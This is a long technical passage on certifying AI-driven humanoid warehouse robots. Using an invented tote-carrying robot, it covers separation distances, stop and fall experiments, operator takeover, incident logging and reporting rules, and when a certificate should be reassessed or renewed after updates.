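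Most of the distance comes from the worker's walking, so shortening the robot's stopping time helps more than slowing the robot down. Cutting the stopping time from 1.5 seconds to 1 second saves about a metre. Halving the robot's speed saves less than half a metre by itself, though it would probably also let the robot stop sooner, which would save more.

A walking robot may not brake evenly, however. If it kept moving at full speed until the end of the 1.5 seconds, the distance would be 4.4 metres before allowances. The formula also assumes that a stopped robot is harmless, but a humanoid of average height (163 cm) could still topple onto someone more than a metre and a half away. Waiting for it to kneel would solve this, but if kneeling took two more seconds, the distance would grow to almost seven metres, and few warehouse aisles have that much room. It seems more practical to let the robot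 stand briefly while workers pass and to require very strong evidence that it won't fall during that time.

Large distances also reduce working time. To limit this loss, robots usually slow down before they stop. In *Data-Driven Configuration of Protective Separation Zones in Collaborative Robot Cells* (2026), an arm begins to slow when someone enters an outer warning field and reaches zero speed at the edge of an inner protective field. In *Learning-augmented robotic automation for real-world manufacturing* (2026), the system instead recalculates the stop zone around each part of a factory robot every 0.1 seconds, so the zone shrinks as the robot slows. Production took 11% longer than it would have without safety stops.

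The tote robot might lose a similar amount of time. The example assumes a worker is within reach 2% of the time. If "within reach" means 1.5 metres and workers are equally likely to be anywhere in the zone, someone will be within 3.7 metres about 12% of the time. The robot would therefore stand still for seven minutes in every hour and fall about seven moves short of its 60.

### Experiments on stopping

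Ding and colleagues measured most of the delays in their G1 cell. In normal operation, the light curtain, safety controller and wireless link together took about a tenth of a second at most. The robot then needed 0.3 to 1.0 seconds to stop. The team gives a worst case of about 1.1 seconds for the whole chain, assuming the wireless link works normally. With the longest delay the system permits before it declares the link lost, the total is nearly 1.3 seconds.

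The G1's task in these tests was to carry a one-inch cube. A larger robot carrying 15 kg may well take longer, so 1.5 seconds is a reasonable working figure for the tote robot, though not a cautious one.

Sun, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Safe-Stoppability Monitors for Humanoid Robots*, asked when a stop would succeed at all. Their fallback brings a G1 to an upright stance from whatever position it is in. They define

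V(x) = the probability that the fallback, started in state x, reaches the stance in time without a fall, collision or other violation

and trained a neural network to estimate V, so that the robot can stop before the estimate gets too low. The training data came from replaying moments of a pick-and-place task in simulation and starting the fallback at each one.

The fallback would have failed at 29% of the moments in one set of 12,564, spread evenly over 54 simulated runs. In most of these failures, the legs were standing still and the arms hit something on their way to the stance. The fallback ignored the surroundings, so a robot reaching into a shelf would raise its arms into the shelf above. The tote robot has to reach into shelves hundreds of times a day, so its fallback needs a way to withdraw its arms.

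On five new runs of the real robot, the monitor correctly identified 94.1% of the unsafe moments, when stopping would fail, but only 70.0% of the safe ones, when stopping would succeed. In simulation, the most cautious setting caught 99.4% of the unsafe moments but accepted just 62% of the safe ones, so a robot using it would constantly interrupt its work. When the simulated floor had more grip than usual, sudden stops tripped the robot, and the monitor's detection rate for unsafe moments fell from 88.8% to 74.7%. A new floor coating in a warehouse could therefore make both the fallback and the monitor less reliable.

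Sun and colleagues argue that a monitor that catches more than 99% of unsafe states satisfies SIL 2, an industrial grade for safety functions. This doesn't follow, because the grade concerns how often a complete safety function fails in use, whereas the 99% is a share of simulated states. A few months later, Ding and two other members of the team concluded more cautiously in their study of the G1 cell that such a monitor can reduce risk but does not by itself support a certifiable claim.

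### Experiments on falling

When a fall is unavoidable, the robot can still influence how it lands. *SafeFall* (Meng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) trained one network to recognise falls and another to control them, using 81,920 simulated sequences with slips, trips, pushes and sensor faults. On a G1, the system reduced peak contact forces by 68.3% and peak joint torques by 78.4% compared with unprotected falls. It prevented 99.3% of impacts on vulnerable parts and mistook fewer than 0.1% of safe cases for falls.

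Other studies support an active fall. In *Unified Humanoid Fall-Safety Policy from a Few Demonstrations* (2025), a G1 that let its joints go limp had the hardest impacts, with peaks above 400 N. *Soft Responsive Materials Enhance Humanoid Safety* (2026) combined soft pads with learned falling motions, and the robot fell repeatedly without structural damage.

These experiments measure damage to the robot, which may have little to do with injury to a person. Meng and colleagues weighted each body part by its importance and replacement cost. An impact on the head or hands counted 2,000 times as much as one on the torso, and the training had no term for hitting a worker underneath. The robot in *Discovering Self-Protective Falling Policy for Humanoid Robot via Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) learned to brace itself with an arm and spread its legs. This protects the robot, but it may also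 swing a metal limb into someone standing nearby.

People also get very little warning. Meng and colleagues treat 100 milliseconds before impact as the minimum time for reliable detection, and a worker walking at 1.6 m/s covers only 16 centimetres in that time. A profile should require a controlled fall because it will probably reduce the force. But a controlled fall may still injure someone, so keeping falls rare and people out of range matters more.

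### What have makers certified?

Agility Robotics has published more about its safeguards than most humanoid makers. After the problem with the external controller, the company put a safety controller inside Digit and added a category 1 stop, which also works when the robot loses communication. Automation World's *Agility Robotics' Digit Shows Promise in Line-Side Operations* reports that the onboard controller provides safety functions at performance level d. That rating alone does not show how often Digit stays upright during a stop.

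According to Agility Robotics' *Beyond the Hype*, an independent laboratory recognised by the US workplace safety regulator has approved Digit on a customer's production line. The company acknowledges that these field evaluations are site-specific, so the approval covers only that installation.

Agility judged that its safeguards were still not enough to protect people nearby, so it kept every deployed Digit behind physical barriers. Digit 5, unveiled in September 2026, is supposed to work without them. NVIDIA says Agility is building its human-detection system on NVIDIA's safety hardware and joining NVIDIA's inspection laboratory. Neither Agility nor Claims Journal's launch coverage reports a certificate for barrier-free work. The coverage also calls legged humanoids less predictable and more dangerous near people than similar machines on wheels. Agility's robots have logged more than 65,000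 hours, but they worked behind barriers, so those hours are little evidence of how safely they would work beside people.

### Degraded modes and human takeover

After some faults, the robot can continue in a degraded mode instead of stopping completely. It might move at a lower speed, stay in a smaller area or stop using a skill that depends on a broken sensor. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* requires an explicit boundary for each degraded mode. If the tote robot loses a camera, the profile might let it put down its current tote and walk slowly to a parking spot, but not start another lift. Without a written limit, an operator under pressure may keep the robot working with a failed camera until the end of the shift.

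A remote operator can help with problems that leave time to think. Suppose the operator needs five seconds to understand the camera image and respond. By then, a worker walking at 1.6 m/s has covered eight metres, and a falling robot has already hit the floor. Automatic protection therefore has to deal with contact and loss of balance, while the operator can decide what to do about a torn label or a jammed tote.

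The robot should hand over control only from a stable condition and give the operator enough information to act. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* recommends including the current task and state, the hazard, the robot's limitations, the available actions and the time remaining. The system should also record when the operator accepts control. Otherwise, the robot may wait for a person who thinks it is still working by itself.

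Operators can also run out of time because they have too many robots. At a safe-success rate of 99%, each tote robot fails about ten moves a day. If each failure takes an operator three minutes, a 100-robot fleet needs 48 hours of operator work in a 16-hour day. Three operators could just manage this if the calls came evenly. They won't, so robots will have to queue for help, and a robot that may wait twenty minutes should kneel while it waits.

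Operators may also lose their connection to the robot. Ding and colleagues cut the link to their G1 in four ways, three times each: they switched off the access point, unplugged an antenna, disconnected a cable and stopped the safety controller. In all 12 trials, the robot reached a balanced standstill within 0.5 to 1.3 seconds. This is clearly better than falling when the connection drops. But 12 successes are compatible with a failure rate of up to 22%, and a busy warehouse may lose its wireless connection often.

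The functions that keep the robot upright, support its load and stop it must run on the robot, so that they still work if the connection fails. Operators should use remote control only where the robot can reach a minimum-risk condition without a connection, as researchers have proposed for remotely driven cars. Commands also need an expiry time. If the link returns after ten seconds, an old instruction to step forward could send the robot towards someone who has come to see why it stopped.

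### Safeguards for the tote robot

The profile for the invented tote robot could require the safeguards and fallback functions below. All figures are illustrative. At 95% confidence, 59 trials without a failure show that a function fails at most 5% of the time, and 299 show that it fails at most 1% of the time.

The controlled stop needs far more trials because the robot uses it so often. If workers approach ten times an hour, the robot makes about 16,700 such stops in the time it takes to complete 100,000 moves, and the profile allows one near miss over that period. If every failed stop counts as a near miss, the assessor needs about 50,000 clean stops. Ten robots in an empty hall, each stopping every ten seconds, would complete these in about 14 hours of running time.

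| Safeguard or fallback function | Requirement | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Separation monitor | Slows the robot as a worker approaches and starts a stop at 3.8 m, or further away if tests show slower stops; performance level d | Move a dummy towards the robot at 1.6 m/s from every side and round corners, 299 times |
| Controlled stop | Stable stance within 1.5 s, with up to 15 kg, from any point in a stride | 50,000 stops at random moments, with varied loads and approved floor surfaces |
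| Emergency stop | Anyone can trigger it; the robot stops, sets down its load and kneels before the power goes off | Press the buttons and say "stop" at random points in 299 moves |
| Load set-down | Withdraws the arms from the shelf and lowers the tote onto a clear surface | Interrupt 59 lifts, 59 carries and 59 placements, sometimes with the nearest surface full |
| Kneel and power off | Kneels if a fault lasts longer than 10 s and stays stable without power | 299 kneels, each followed by a push with the power off |
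| Speed and force limits | A separate controller blocks any command beyond the limits | Replace the policy with a program that sends dangerous commands |
| Link-loss response | Stops without outside help and discards old commands | Cut the connection in four ways, 59 times each, then restore it |
| Energy reserve | Keeps enough charge and cooling to set down the load and kneel | Repeat the set-down and kneeling tests at the lowest permitted charge and highest permitted temperature |
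| Degraded mode | After a camera fails, allows no new lifts and only slow walking to a parking spot | Block or freeze each camera 59 times during different parts of a move |
| Fall response | Takes up a tested falling posture, sounds an alarm and stays down | Trip the robot beside and onto a dummy that measures force |
| Restart control | Only a trained worker who can see the zone may restart the robot | Clear each type of fault and confirm that the robot stays still; attempt a restart from outside the zone |

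## What must be monitored and reported in use?

Tests before approval can show that the tote robot stops in time on the day of the test. A year later its joints may have worn and a contractor may have polished the floor, so the profile also needs three duties that continue while the robot is in use. The robot has to monitor itself and its surroundings so that it can react within seconds. The operator has to keep records so that someone can later work out what happened. The operator or the maker also has to report certain events to an authority, which can then look for the same fault at other sites. A company can do well at one of these duties and badly at the others, for example by keeping excellent records but never sharing them with anyone outside the company.

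### Monitoring by the robot

*Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* lists five items to specify for each monitored condition. The table gives them for the tote robot's stopping time, with illustrative figures.

| Item | Entry for stopping time |
|---|---|
| Assumption | The robot reaches a stable stance within 1.5 s of a stop command, with up to 15 kg |
| Signal and update rate | Time from command to standstill, measured at every stop, about 160 times a day |
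| Threshold | Any stop longer than 1.5 s, or an average above 1.3 s over the last 100 stops |
| Response and deadline | After one slow stop, set down the load and kneel before any other move; after a high average, inspect the floor and leg joints before the next shift |
| Responsible person | The site supervisor confirms the event, and the maker's safety engineer clears the robot to return |

The robot's separation distance of 3.8 metres depends on the 1.5-second limit, and the average is meant to catch slow decline. The survey's other signs of shrinking safety margins include repeated replanning, longer task times and more frequent use of safeguards. If the robot starts to need a second grasp for one tote in twenty instead of one in fifty, its gripper pads are probably wearing out, even if it hasn't dropped anything yet.

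Monitors can also fail because of stale data, a wrong threshold or too many alerts. Suppose each robot monitors 20 conditions and each one raises a false alarm once in 1,000 moves. One robot would produce about 19 false alarms a day, and a fleet of 100 would produce one every 30 seconds. The profile should therefore limit the alerts that go to a person. It should also specify what the robot does when a signal disappears. For stopping time, a missing measurement should count as a slow stop.

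### What a log must hold

If the robot brushes a worker's shoulder while carrying a tote, investigators need to know whether the scanner detected the worker late, the monitor reacted late or the legs stopped late, because each fault requires a different repair.

*Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* recommends logging the system and model versions, hardware configuration, task, relevant observations, proposed and executed actions, authorisations, interventions, timing and outcome. Recording proposed and executed actions separately helps locate faults. If the policy proposed a step towards a worker and a safeguard blocked it, the safeguard worked but the policy needs attention. If the robot stepped forward when the policy had proposed standing still, the fault is in the control system.

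All the clocks must also be synchronised. The worker and the robot approach each other at up to 2.6 m/s, so a 0.3-second difference between the scanner's clock and the motor controller's shifts the apparent gap between worker and robot by up to 78 centimetres, enough to make a late stop look timely.

The log also has to start before the event. US crash-reporting rules count an automated driving system as engaged if it was active at any time in the 30 seconds before a crash, partly to allow for handovers between the system and a person. A similar window would suit the tote robot, whose remote operator might take over just before a collision. The robot could save full sensor data from 30 seconds before an event to 30 seconds after it, and only a short summary of uneventful moves.

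Ando recommends basing such evidence on telemetry, the data a robot records automatically, rather than only on labels people add afterwards. That is good advice for anything the robot can measure, but workers' reports are still needed for near misses its sensors don't detect.

### Events short of injury

If the tote robot were exactly at its illustrative limits, it would have 100 near misses for every minor injury, so near misses give a much earlier warning. The ratio isn't fixed, though. The number of totes that land beside workers is little help in estimating how often the robot might fall on someone, so the operator should count each kind of near miss separately.

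Near misses also need an objective definition, or the count will depend on who was watching. For the tote robot, a near miss could be a tote landing within 1.5 metres of a worker or the robot falling within 3 metres of one.

Several other events deserve a record:

- An unsafe success, such as delivering a tote on time after walking too close to someone, would look like good work in a productivity report.
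- An unexpected stop may be justified, but a cluster of stops at one shelf suggests a sensor problem or a bad layout.
- Repeated retries can show that a grasp is becoming unreliable, even when the last attempt succeeds.
- A human correction, such as a worker straightening a crooked tote, can hide a failure completely.

Human corrections are probably the hardest to record, because reporting one takes longer than the two seconds needed to straighten a tote. A button on the conveyor would capture more of them than a form.

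### Existing reporting duties

From January 2027, Article 10(9) of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), the Machinery Regulation, requires manufacturers to immediately correct, withdraw or recall a machine they have reason to believe does not conform to the regulation. If the machine also presents a risk to health or safety, they must immediately inform the national authorities. Nonconformity, rather than an accident, triggers these duties. The article does not require a warehouse using the machine to report anything to the manufacturer.

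The regulation does make some use of near misses, since the Commission must take account of known accidents and serious "close calls" when it considers which machines need stricter assessment. Member states supply this information every five years, for machine categories that are already on the stricter lists or that a member state is concerned are missing from them. Five years is a long time for a technology that changes every few months, and a state can only report the close calls it has heard about.

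Article 73 of the EU's AI Act would be a better fit, because it requires providers of high-risk AI systems to report serious incidents to the market surveillance authority, normally within 15 days of learning of them, or ten if someone has died. But since the Digital Omnibus, it no longer covers a robot's safety components, and the similar duties planned under the Machinery Regulation are not due until August 2028. Until then, Article 73 could cover a robot only if its AI were high-risk for another reason, such as the warehouse also using it to evaluate workers' performance.

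In the United States, employers must report a workplace death to the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) within eight hours, and an amputation, the loss of an eye or a hospital admission within 24 hours. Most employers must also log injuries that need more than first aid or lead to time off or restricted work. OSHA's forms have a field for the object that harmed the employee, but none for the software it was running.

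The most developed scheme is for cars. NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) requires named companies to report certain crashes on public roads that involve automated driving or advanced driver assistance. They have five days to report a crash if someone is killed or taken to hospital, a pedestrian or cyclist is hit, or an airbag goes off. For automated driving systems, the five-day deadline also applies if a vehicle needs towing. Companies must report less serious crashes of these systems, such as those where damage is likely to exceed $1,000, by the 15th of the next month. An unverified allegation in a news story or lawsuit is enough to start the reporting period. Companies that do not report can face civil penalties of up to $27,874 per violation per day.

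In May 2026 NHTSA decided to keep the order unchanged for now. According to its *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026), it turned down requests to collect data on near misses and total mileage, mainly because of the extra burden on companies. It also plans to turn the three-year order into a permanent regulation.

The table compares the four duties and applies each to a tote robot that hits a worker without causing an injury.

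| Duty | Trigger | Deadline | Recipient and publicity | Robot hits a worker, no injury |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machinery Regulation, Article 10(9): maker | Machine does not conform and presents a risk | Immediately | National authorities; no routine publication | Only if the maker has reason to suspect a defect |
| AI Act, Article 73: provider | Serious incident, such as death or serious harm to health | Usually 15 days; ten after a death | Market surveillance authority; no routine publication | Nothing |
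| US workplace rules: employer | Death or severe injury; a log entry for many lesser injuries | 8 or 24 hours; seven days for the log | OSHA, which publishes much of the data it receives | Nothing |
| US Standing General Order: vehicle maker or operator | Listed crashes on public roads | Five days or monthly | NHTSA, which publishes the data monthly with some redactions | Nothing, because the robot is not a road vehicle |

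Only Article 10(9) might apply. The robot should have stopped 3.8 metres away, so a collision is a good reason to suspect a defect, but the maker has to hear about it first. The order for cars defines a crash as an impact that causes, or allegedly causes, damage or injury, so a driverless car that touched a pedestrian harmlessly might not need a report either.

### Incidents in 2025 and 2026

There is little public evidence about accidents with humanoids, and most of it comes from videos, news stories and court papers. In a video that circulated widely in May 2025, a Unitree humanoid hanging from a small crane suddenly thrashed its arms and legs while people stood nearby. The video shows that a humanoid can move violently without warning, but it can't show how often this happens or which software was responsible. For automated driving systems, by contrast, NHTSA expects about 5,400 crash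 reports a year.

The OECD runs a public monitor of AI incidents with AI-generated summaries of news coverage. Its entry *AI-Powered Humanoid Robots Spark Job Loss Concerns in US Logistics Warehouses* (2026) describes a livestream in which robots from the US company Figure AI sorted over 10,000 packages. The robots occasionally paused for errors, and the entry records no immediate harm. Even if every package counted as an independent trial with no unsafe outcome, the livestream would only support a limit of about one unsafe outcome in 3,300 packages. The tote robot's near-miss limit is 30 times stricter. A useful log would also include the number of pauses, their causes and how close people were.

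The most detailed allegations about a humanoid maker's safety practices also concern Figure AI. Bloomberg Law's *Figure AI Worker Sues Over Firing After Raising Safety Risks* (2025) reports that Robert Gruendel, Figure AI's former head of product safety, sued in federal court in California on 21 November 2025, claiming that the company fired him days after he raised safety concerns with executives.

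DDG's *Safety of Humanoid Robots and Whistleblower Protections* (2025), a French law firm's summary of the complaint, lists the main allegations. Impact tests showed that the F.02 robot could exert far more force than it takes to fracture an adult's skull. A robot narrowly missed an employee when it struck a refrigerator hard enough to leave a deep dent. The company had no formal system for reporting incidents or tracking near misses, and it removed a safety feature for aesthetic reasons without the safety team's approval. According to Futurism, the suit also alleges that weekly safety meetings gradually became quarterly.

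*Engineer says he was fired* (Ngo, 2025) reports that Figure AI rejects the allegations and says it dismissed Gruendel for poor performance. No ruling or settlement appears to have become public by early December 2026, so the claims remain unproven. A verdict might not settle the safety questions, because the case is about whether the company retaliated against an employee. The refrigerator incident is still a good example of an event that current rules don't cover, because if it happened as alleged, nobody was hurt and none of the US duties in the table would have required a report.

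### Why counts need exposure data

Suppose warehouse A has ten tote robots and reports 20 near misses in a year, while warehouse B has one tote robot and reports five. A has more near misses in total but fewer per robot, with two compared with B's five.

| Measure | Warehouse A | Warehouse B |
|---|---|---|
| Near misses | 20 | 5 |
| Moves | 3,504,000 | 350,400 |
| Near misses per move | 1 in 175,200 | 1 in 70,080 |
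| Share of moves with a worker within reach | 2% | 10% |
| Near misses per move with a worker within reach | 1 in 3,504 | 1 in 7,008 |

B has the higher rate of near misses per move, and it exceeds the profile's limit of one in 100,000. But B's robot causes half as many near misses per move made close to someone, so the problem is probably the layout or the shift pattern, which brings workers near the robot too often. With only five events at B, chance could also explain the difference. An assessor needs the rate per move to check the limit, and the rate per move made close to someone to find out what to fix.

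Ando suggests a statistical model for counts of human interventions that takes operating exposure into account. In a common form, for near misses,

log(expected near misses) = log(exposed moves) + b₀ + b₁x

where x could be 1 for a new software version and 0 for the old one. If b₁ is 0.69, the new version has about twice as many near misses for the same exposure. Without the exposure term, a busy month could look like a bad update.

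NHTSA does not collect total mileage under its order, and the agency says the order is not designed for comparing companies on equal terms. Omitting mileage is defensible when the aim is to find defects quickly, since investigators can ask for it later. Certification involves checking incident rates, so a certification profile must require exposure data, such as mileage, from the start.

Under-reporting has a similar effect. If people report only a share r of near misses, n moves without a report support a limit of roughly 3/(nr) instead of 3/n. With full reporting, the pilot of 300,000 moves supports the limit of one in 100,000. If workers report half of all near misses, the pilot supports only one in 50,000, and it would have to be twice as long to support one in 100,000.

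An operator can estimate r by comparing two sources. Suppose the robots' sensors flag 40 near misses, workers report 30, and 20 appear in both sets. The workers caught half of the events the sensors flagged, so if the two sources are independent, the true total is about 30/0.5, or 60. Together they found 50, so they missed about ten. The true total is probably higher than 60, because the sensors and the workers may both miss an event behind a shelf.

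Carmakers' crash reports have related problems. Consumer Reports complained in 2025 that the amended order did not meaningfully address under-reporting. NHTSA acknowledges that under earlier versions, companies sometimes confused automated driving with driver assistance. The agency checks police reports, news stories and complaints for missing crashes, but it declined to require independent verification, which would delay reports. For robots inside a private warehouse, there may be no police report or news story to check.

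### A reporting table for the tote robot

NHTSA estimates that each crash report takes about two hours of staff time. At the tote robot's illustrative limits, a fleet of 100 would drop about 35,000 totes a year with nobody nearby, and reporting each drop would take 70,000 hours. Reporting each near miss would take about 700 hours, which is reasonable because near misses give the best early warning available. The profile should therefore require individual reports for near misses and anything worse, and automatic totals for the rest. It can make these duties conditions of approval without a new law. The deadlines below are illustrative.

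| Event | Record | Report | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | Full log, preserved for investigators | Authority, assessor and maker within 24 hours | Summary of each event |
| Minor injury or unintended contact with a person | Full log | Assessor and maker within five days | Summary of each event |
| Near miss | Full log | Assessor and maker within five days | Quarterly rate |
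| Safeguard failure with nobody nearby | Full log | Maker within 24 hours, assessor within five days | Quarterly rate |
| Drop with nobody nearby, unsafe success, unexpected stop, repeated retry or human correction | Automatic entry where possible, otherwise a button press | Monthly totals to maker and assessor | Yearly rate |
| Exposure | Hours, moves, and moves with a worker within reach | With the monthly totals | With every published rate |

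### Privacy, trade secrets and liability

A robot that records near misses also records where people walk, how fast they work and when they rest. If managers use those records to discipline staff, workers will avoid the cameras and stop reporting problems. The profile should ban that use. For routine movements, the robot can store distances without images or names and delete them after, say, a month. It needs video only around events, and only investigators should have access to it.

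Trade secrets are a weaker reason for withholding information. NHTSA lets companies request confidentiality for only three fields of a crash report: the version of the automation, whether the vehicle was inside its operating domain, and the written account of the crash. But other operators would need these three most to judge whether the same thing could happen to them. A robot's certificate should already name the approved version and domain, so there is little reason to hide them after an accident. The written account may contain real secrets, such as a customer's warehouse layout, which the maker could redact from the public copy.

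Fear of liability is harder to address, because a frank report can become evidence in a lawsuit. US aviation offers a partial model. NASA collects confidential safety reports from pilots and others, and the aviation regulator usually waives penalties for an unintentional violation if the person reported it promptly. A robot scheme could protect workers and engineers in the same way, and let them report directly to the assessor if they don't trust their employer. But the scheme should not let a company withhold the logs from someone its robot has injured, because that person may have no other way to prove what happened.

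## When should a certificate be reassessed, downgraded, suspended or renewed?

A certificate for the tote robot covers one system, one kind of work and one body of evidence, and any of these can change soon after the assessor signs it. The profile therefore needs four measures. Reassessment is a new check, full or partial, of whether the certificate is still justified. A downgrade keeps the certificate in force but limits the permitted use, for example to work only while the zone is empty. Suspension stops the approved use until the holder meets stated conditions. Renewal extends the certificate past its end date. If none of these is enough, the certifier withdraws the certificate and the maker has to apply again.

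### What should trigger a measure?

*Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* gives four reasons for a downgrade: expired evidence, loss of monitoring, unresolved incidents, and a change in the robot's configuration or operating domain. According to the paper, a claim can also lapse without any obvious failure, for example after someone recalibrates a sensor or changes a cloud service. The table applies these ideas to the invented tote robot, with illustrative responses.

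| Trigger | Example | First response |
|---|---|---|
| Change to the system | The maker retrains the policy | Partial reassessment before release |
| Change in use | A worker asks the robot to unload pallets | Refusal, then reassessment if the operator wants the new task |
| Incident | A tote crushes a worker's foot | Suspension |
| Drift in field data | Drops rise from one in 5,000 moves to one in 1,500 | Partial reassessment |
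| Loss of monitoring | The near-miss sensors fail for a whole shift | Work only while the zone is empty |
| New knowledge of a hazard | Another warehouse finds that the same scanner misses people who kneel | Work only while the zone is empty, until tests show whether this robot has the fault |
| Passing of time | The certificate nears its end date | Renewal review |

New knowledge is the easiest trigger to miss, because nothing about the robot has changed. The certifier has to share what it learns at one site with every other certificate holder whose robots use the same part.

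The survey recommends an impact analysis that connects each change to the claims, assumptions and tests it affects. It doesn't ask for a full reassessment after every change, which would be too expensive. If a technician replaces the tote robot's scanner, the claim about separation from workers needs new evidence, so the assessor repeats the 299 approaches with a dummy. The results of the 3,000 grasping trials remain valid. A new balance controller affects nearly everything, including how the robot stops, falls and carries a load.

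### Renewal under the Machinery Regulation

Annex VII of the European Union's Machinery Regulation sets out a detailed procedure for renewing type-examination certificates, which a notified body issues after examining a design and a specimen. The tote robot's maker might need such a certificate if a learned safety function brings the robot under compulsory third-party assessment, and then only for that function.

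A certificate lasts at most five years, and so does each renewal. The maker must tell the notified body about every modification that may affect the machine's conformity or the conditions of the certificate. Each such modification needs additional approval, which the notified body gives as an addition to the original certificate.

The maker must also keep the machine up to date with the state of the art, and the notified body must follow new developments and decide whether they call for further investigation. A certificate can therefore come up for review even if the machine has not changed since approval.

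The maker must apply for renewal between 12 and 6 months before the certificate expires. If it expires on 1 March 2032, the application has to arrive between 1 March and 1 September 2031. A maker that misses this window can still get an addition to the certificate, but the expiry date stays the same.

Under a simplified route, the notified body renews a certificate without new tests if the maker confirms that neither the machine's design nor the state of the art has changed, and the body agrees. This suits a vehicle lift. A robot with monthly updates to its certified function would never qualify, and one with five-year-old software probably wouldn't either, because the state of the art would have changed.

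If a review shows that the certificate is no longer valid, the notified body withdraws it and the maker must stop placing the machine on the market. Annex VII doesn't require robots already in use to stop operating. Stopping them takes a separate decision by national market surveillance authorities, which can require corrections or a recall. A certification profile should make a valid certificate a condition of use as well as of sale.

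A five-year term also seems too long for a learned robot. One year would be a better first term, partly because 100 tote robots would make about 35 million moves in that time. That is slightly more than the 30 million clean moves needed to test the illustrative limit for minor injuries.

### What counts as a substantial modification?

The Machinery Regulation has a separate test for changes to a machine after its sale. A change is a "substantial modification" only if it meets all of these conditions:

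- someone makes it by physical or digital means after the machine is on the market or in service;
- the manufacturer did not foresee or plan it;
- it affects safety by creating a new hazard or increasing an existing risk;
- it then requires either new guards or protective devices that involve modifying the safety control system, or additional measures to ensure stability or mechanical strength.

Anyone who makes such a change takes on the manufacturer's legal duties, including a new conformity assessment. A warehouse that modifies its own robot in this way can therefore be legally treated as its manufacturer, even if it never sells the robot. People who modify a machine for their own non-professional use are exempt.

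Suppose the warehouse fits a gripper that the maker never approved and that weighs two kilograms more than the original. This is probably a substantial modification, because the extra weight sits far in front of the robot's feet and the robot needs a new protective measure to stay upright. The same gripper would not count if the maker had listed it as an option from the start. A lighter, softer gripper might not count either, because it might not need any new protection.

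A fine-tuned policy is harder to classify. If the maker planned the update, it isn't a substantial modification, although a type-examination certificate may still need an addition. If the warehouse fine-tunes the policy on its own recordings, the maker didn't plan the change, but it may still not meet the last condition for a substantial modification. For example, the robot might carry totes higher under the new policy and so need 1.8 seconds to stop instead of 1.5. By the formula used earlier, the separation distance would grow from 3.8 to about 4.4 metres. A worker 4 metres away would no longer be safe under the existing monitor's old setting, so the warehouse would have to change it. It is unclear whether that counts as adding a protective device.

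A new task given only by instruction probably isn't a modification. If a supervisor types "unload the pallets by the door", the hardware and software stay the same, but the robot now handles shrink wrap, loose boxes and forklift traffic. The regulation deals with this by requiring the maker to consider intended use and foreseeable misuse before sale. Of the three changes, the new task could add the most hazards, but it is the least likely to trigger a new assessment under this test. A profile therefore shouldn't rely on the legal definition, and should require at least an impact analysis for any departure from what the certificate lists, including its permitted tasks.

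### Frequent updates

Makers of learned robots want to update them often, because each month of operation supplies new recordings to train on. With monthly updates, a fleet of 100 tote robots would make only about 2.9 million moves with each version, a tenth of the number needed to test the minor-injury limit. Testing the near-miss limit with ten robots would take until the next version was due.

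Some of the old evidence still applies after the policy is retrained. Records of how often workers come near the robot remain useful if its routes and the shift pattern stay the same. Reliability data for the scanner and the separate stopping function also remain useful. Drops and collisions under the old policy are much weaker evidence about the new one, because retraining can change any of the policy's behaviour. The maker can pool a year's moves across twelve versions to support a claim about the scanner, but not about grasping.

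Developers have known for decades that a neural network trained on something new can lose part of what it could do before, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. There is little public data on updates to working robots, but in the 2026 experiment by Fan and colleagues, the retraining that made π0.5 safer also lowered its task success by 0.8 percentage points. That drop is small for a laboratory experiment, but the same drop could take the tote robot below the illustrative minimum of 99%.

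An update can also make a robot worse at some tasks while improving its average performance. Suppose an update halves the tote robot's failure rate on ordinary totes, from 1% to 0.5%, but raises it from 1% to 6% on shiny ones, which make up 5% of the work. The overall failure rate still falls from 1% to about 0.8%. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* says that better average benchmark performance is not enough to justify releasing an update. Regression tests, which check that old abilities still work, need separate results for each kind of tote, floor and encounter with a worker.

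### Approving changes in advance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has a method for medical devices that contain AI. In a predetermined change control plan, the maker describes future changes and their tests when it first applies for authorisation. If the FDA authorises the plan, the maker can later make those changes without a new application. FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) divides a plan into three parts:

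1. A description of each planned change, including whether it will be automatic or manual, the same on all devices or different at each site, and how often it will happen.
2. A protocol for developing, testing and releasing each change, with pass criteria fixed in advance.
3. An assessment of the benefits and risks of the changes, and of how the tests will control the risks.

The FDA's August 2025 version keeps these parts. The changes must stay within the device's intended use, and the agency recommends keeping them specific, limited in number and verifiable by the maker. If a retrained model misses its pass criteria, the maker can't release it under the plan. A significant change outside the plan will probably need a new application, as will most changes to the plan itself. *Regulatory and scientific frameworks for AI-driven biosensor technologies in antimicrobial resistance monitoring*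 also notes that a plan is not blanket permission for autonomous learning, new uses or unrestricted replacement of the model.

*Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System for the Non-Invasive Diagnosis* (Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues, 2026), a study partly by the device's maker, shows how a plan works. It tested an update to software that helps diagnose a scarring disease of the lungs. The researchers ran the old and new versions on the same 300 patients, whose data the developers had not used for training. The plan had specified in advance that the new version could perform at most 10 percentage points worse. The share of diseased patients detected rose from 41.0% to 44.6%, and the share of other patients correctly ruled out rose from 86.6% to 88.0%. The update passed, although these gains were too small to rule out chance. The old version remains as a fallback for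 patients whose lung-function data are missing.

The published figures also imply that the new version corrected eight of the old version's mistakes and made two new ones, so it was better overall but worse for two patients.

A robot maker couldn't copy this test exactly, because a robot's actions determine what its camera sees next, while stored scans stay the same whatever the software outputs. If a new policy reaches for the tote from the left instead of the right, the old recordings no longer match what it is doing. Each update therefore needs new trials, in simulation and on real robots.

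The margin would also have to be much smaller. A margin of ten percentage points would let the tote robot's safe success rate fall from 99% to 89%, or more than 100 failed moves a day. To show with 95% confidence that the failure rate has risen by no more than half a percentage point, a tester needs about 4,900 moves with each version. If both versions fail 1% of the time, the update then has an 80% chance of passing. One robot would need about five working days per version, which is practical every few months.

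A plan for the tote robot might look like this, again with illustrative figures.

| Change | Approved in advance? | Evidence before full release |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining on more recordings of approved totes | Yes | 4,900 moves with each version, separate results for each tote type, all boundary tests, then a month on ten robots |
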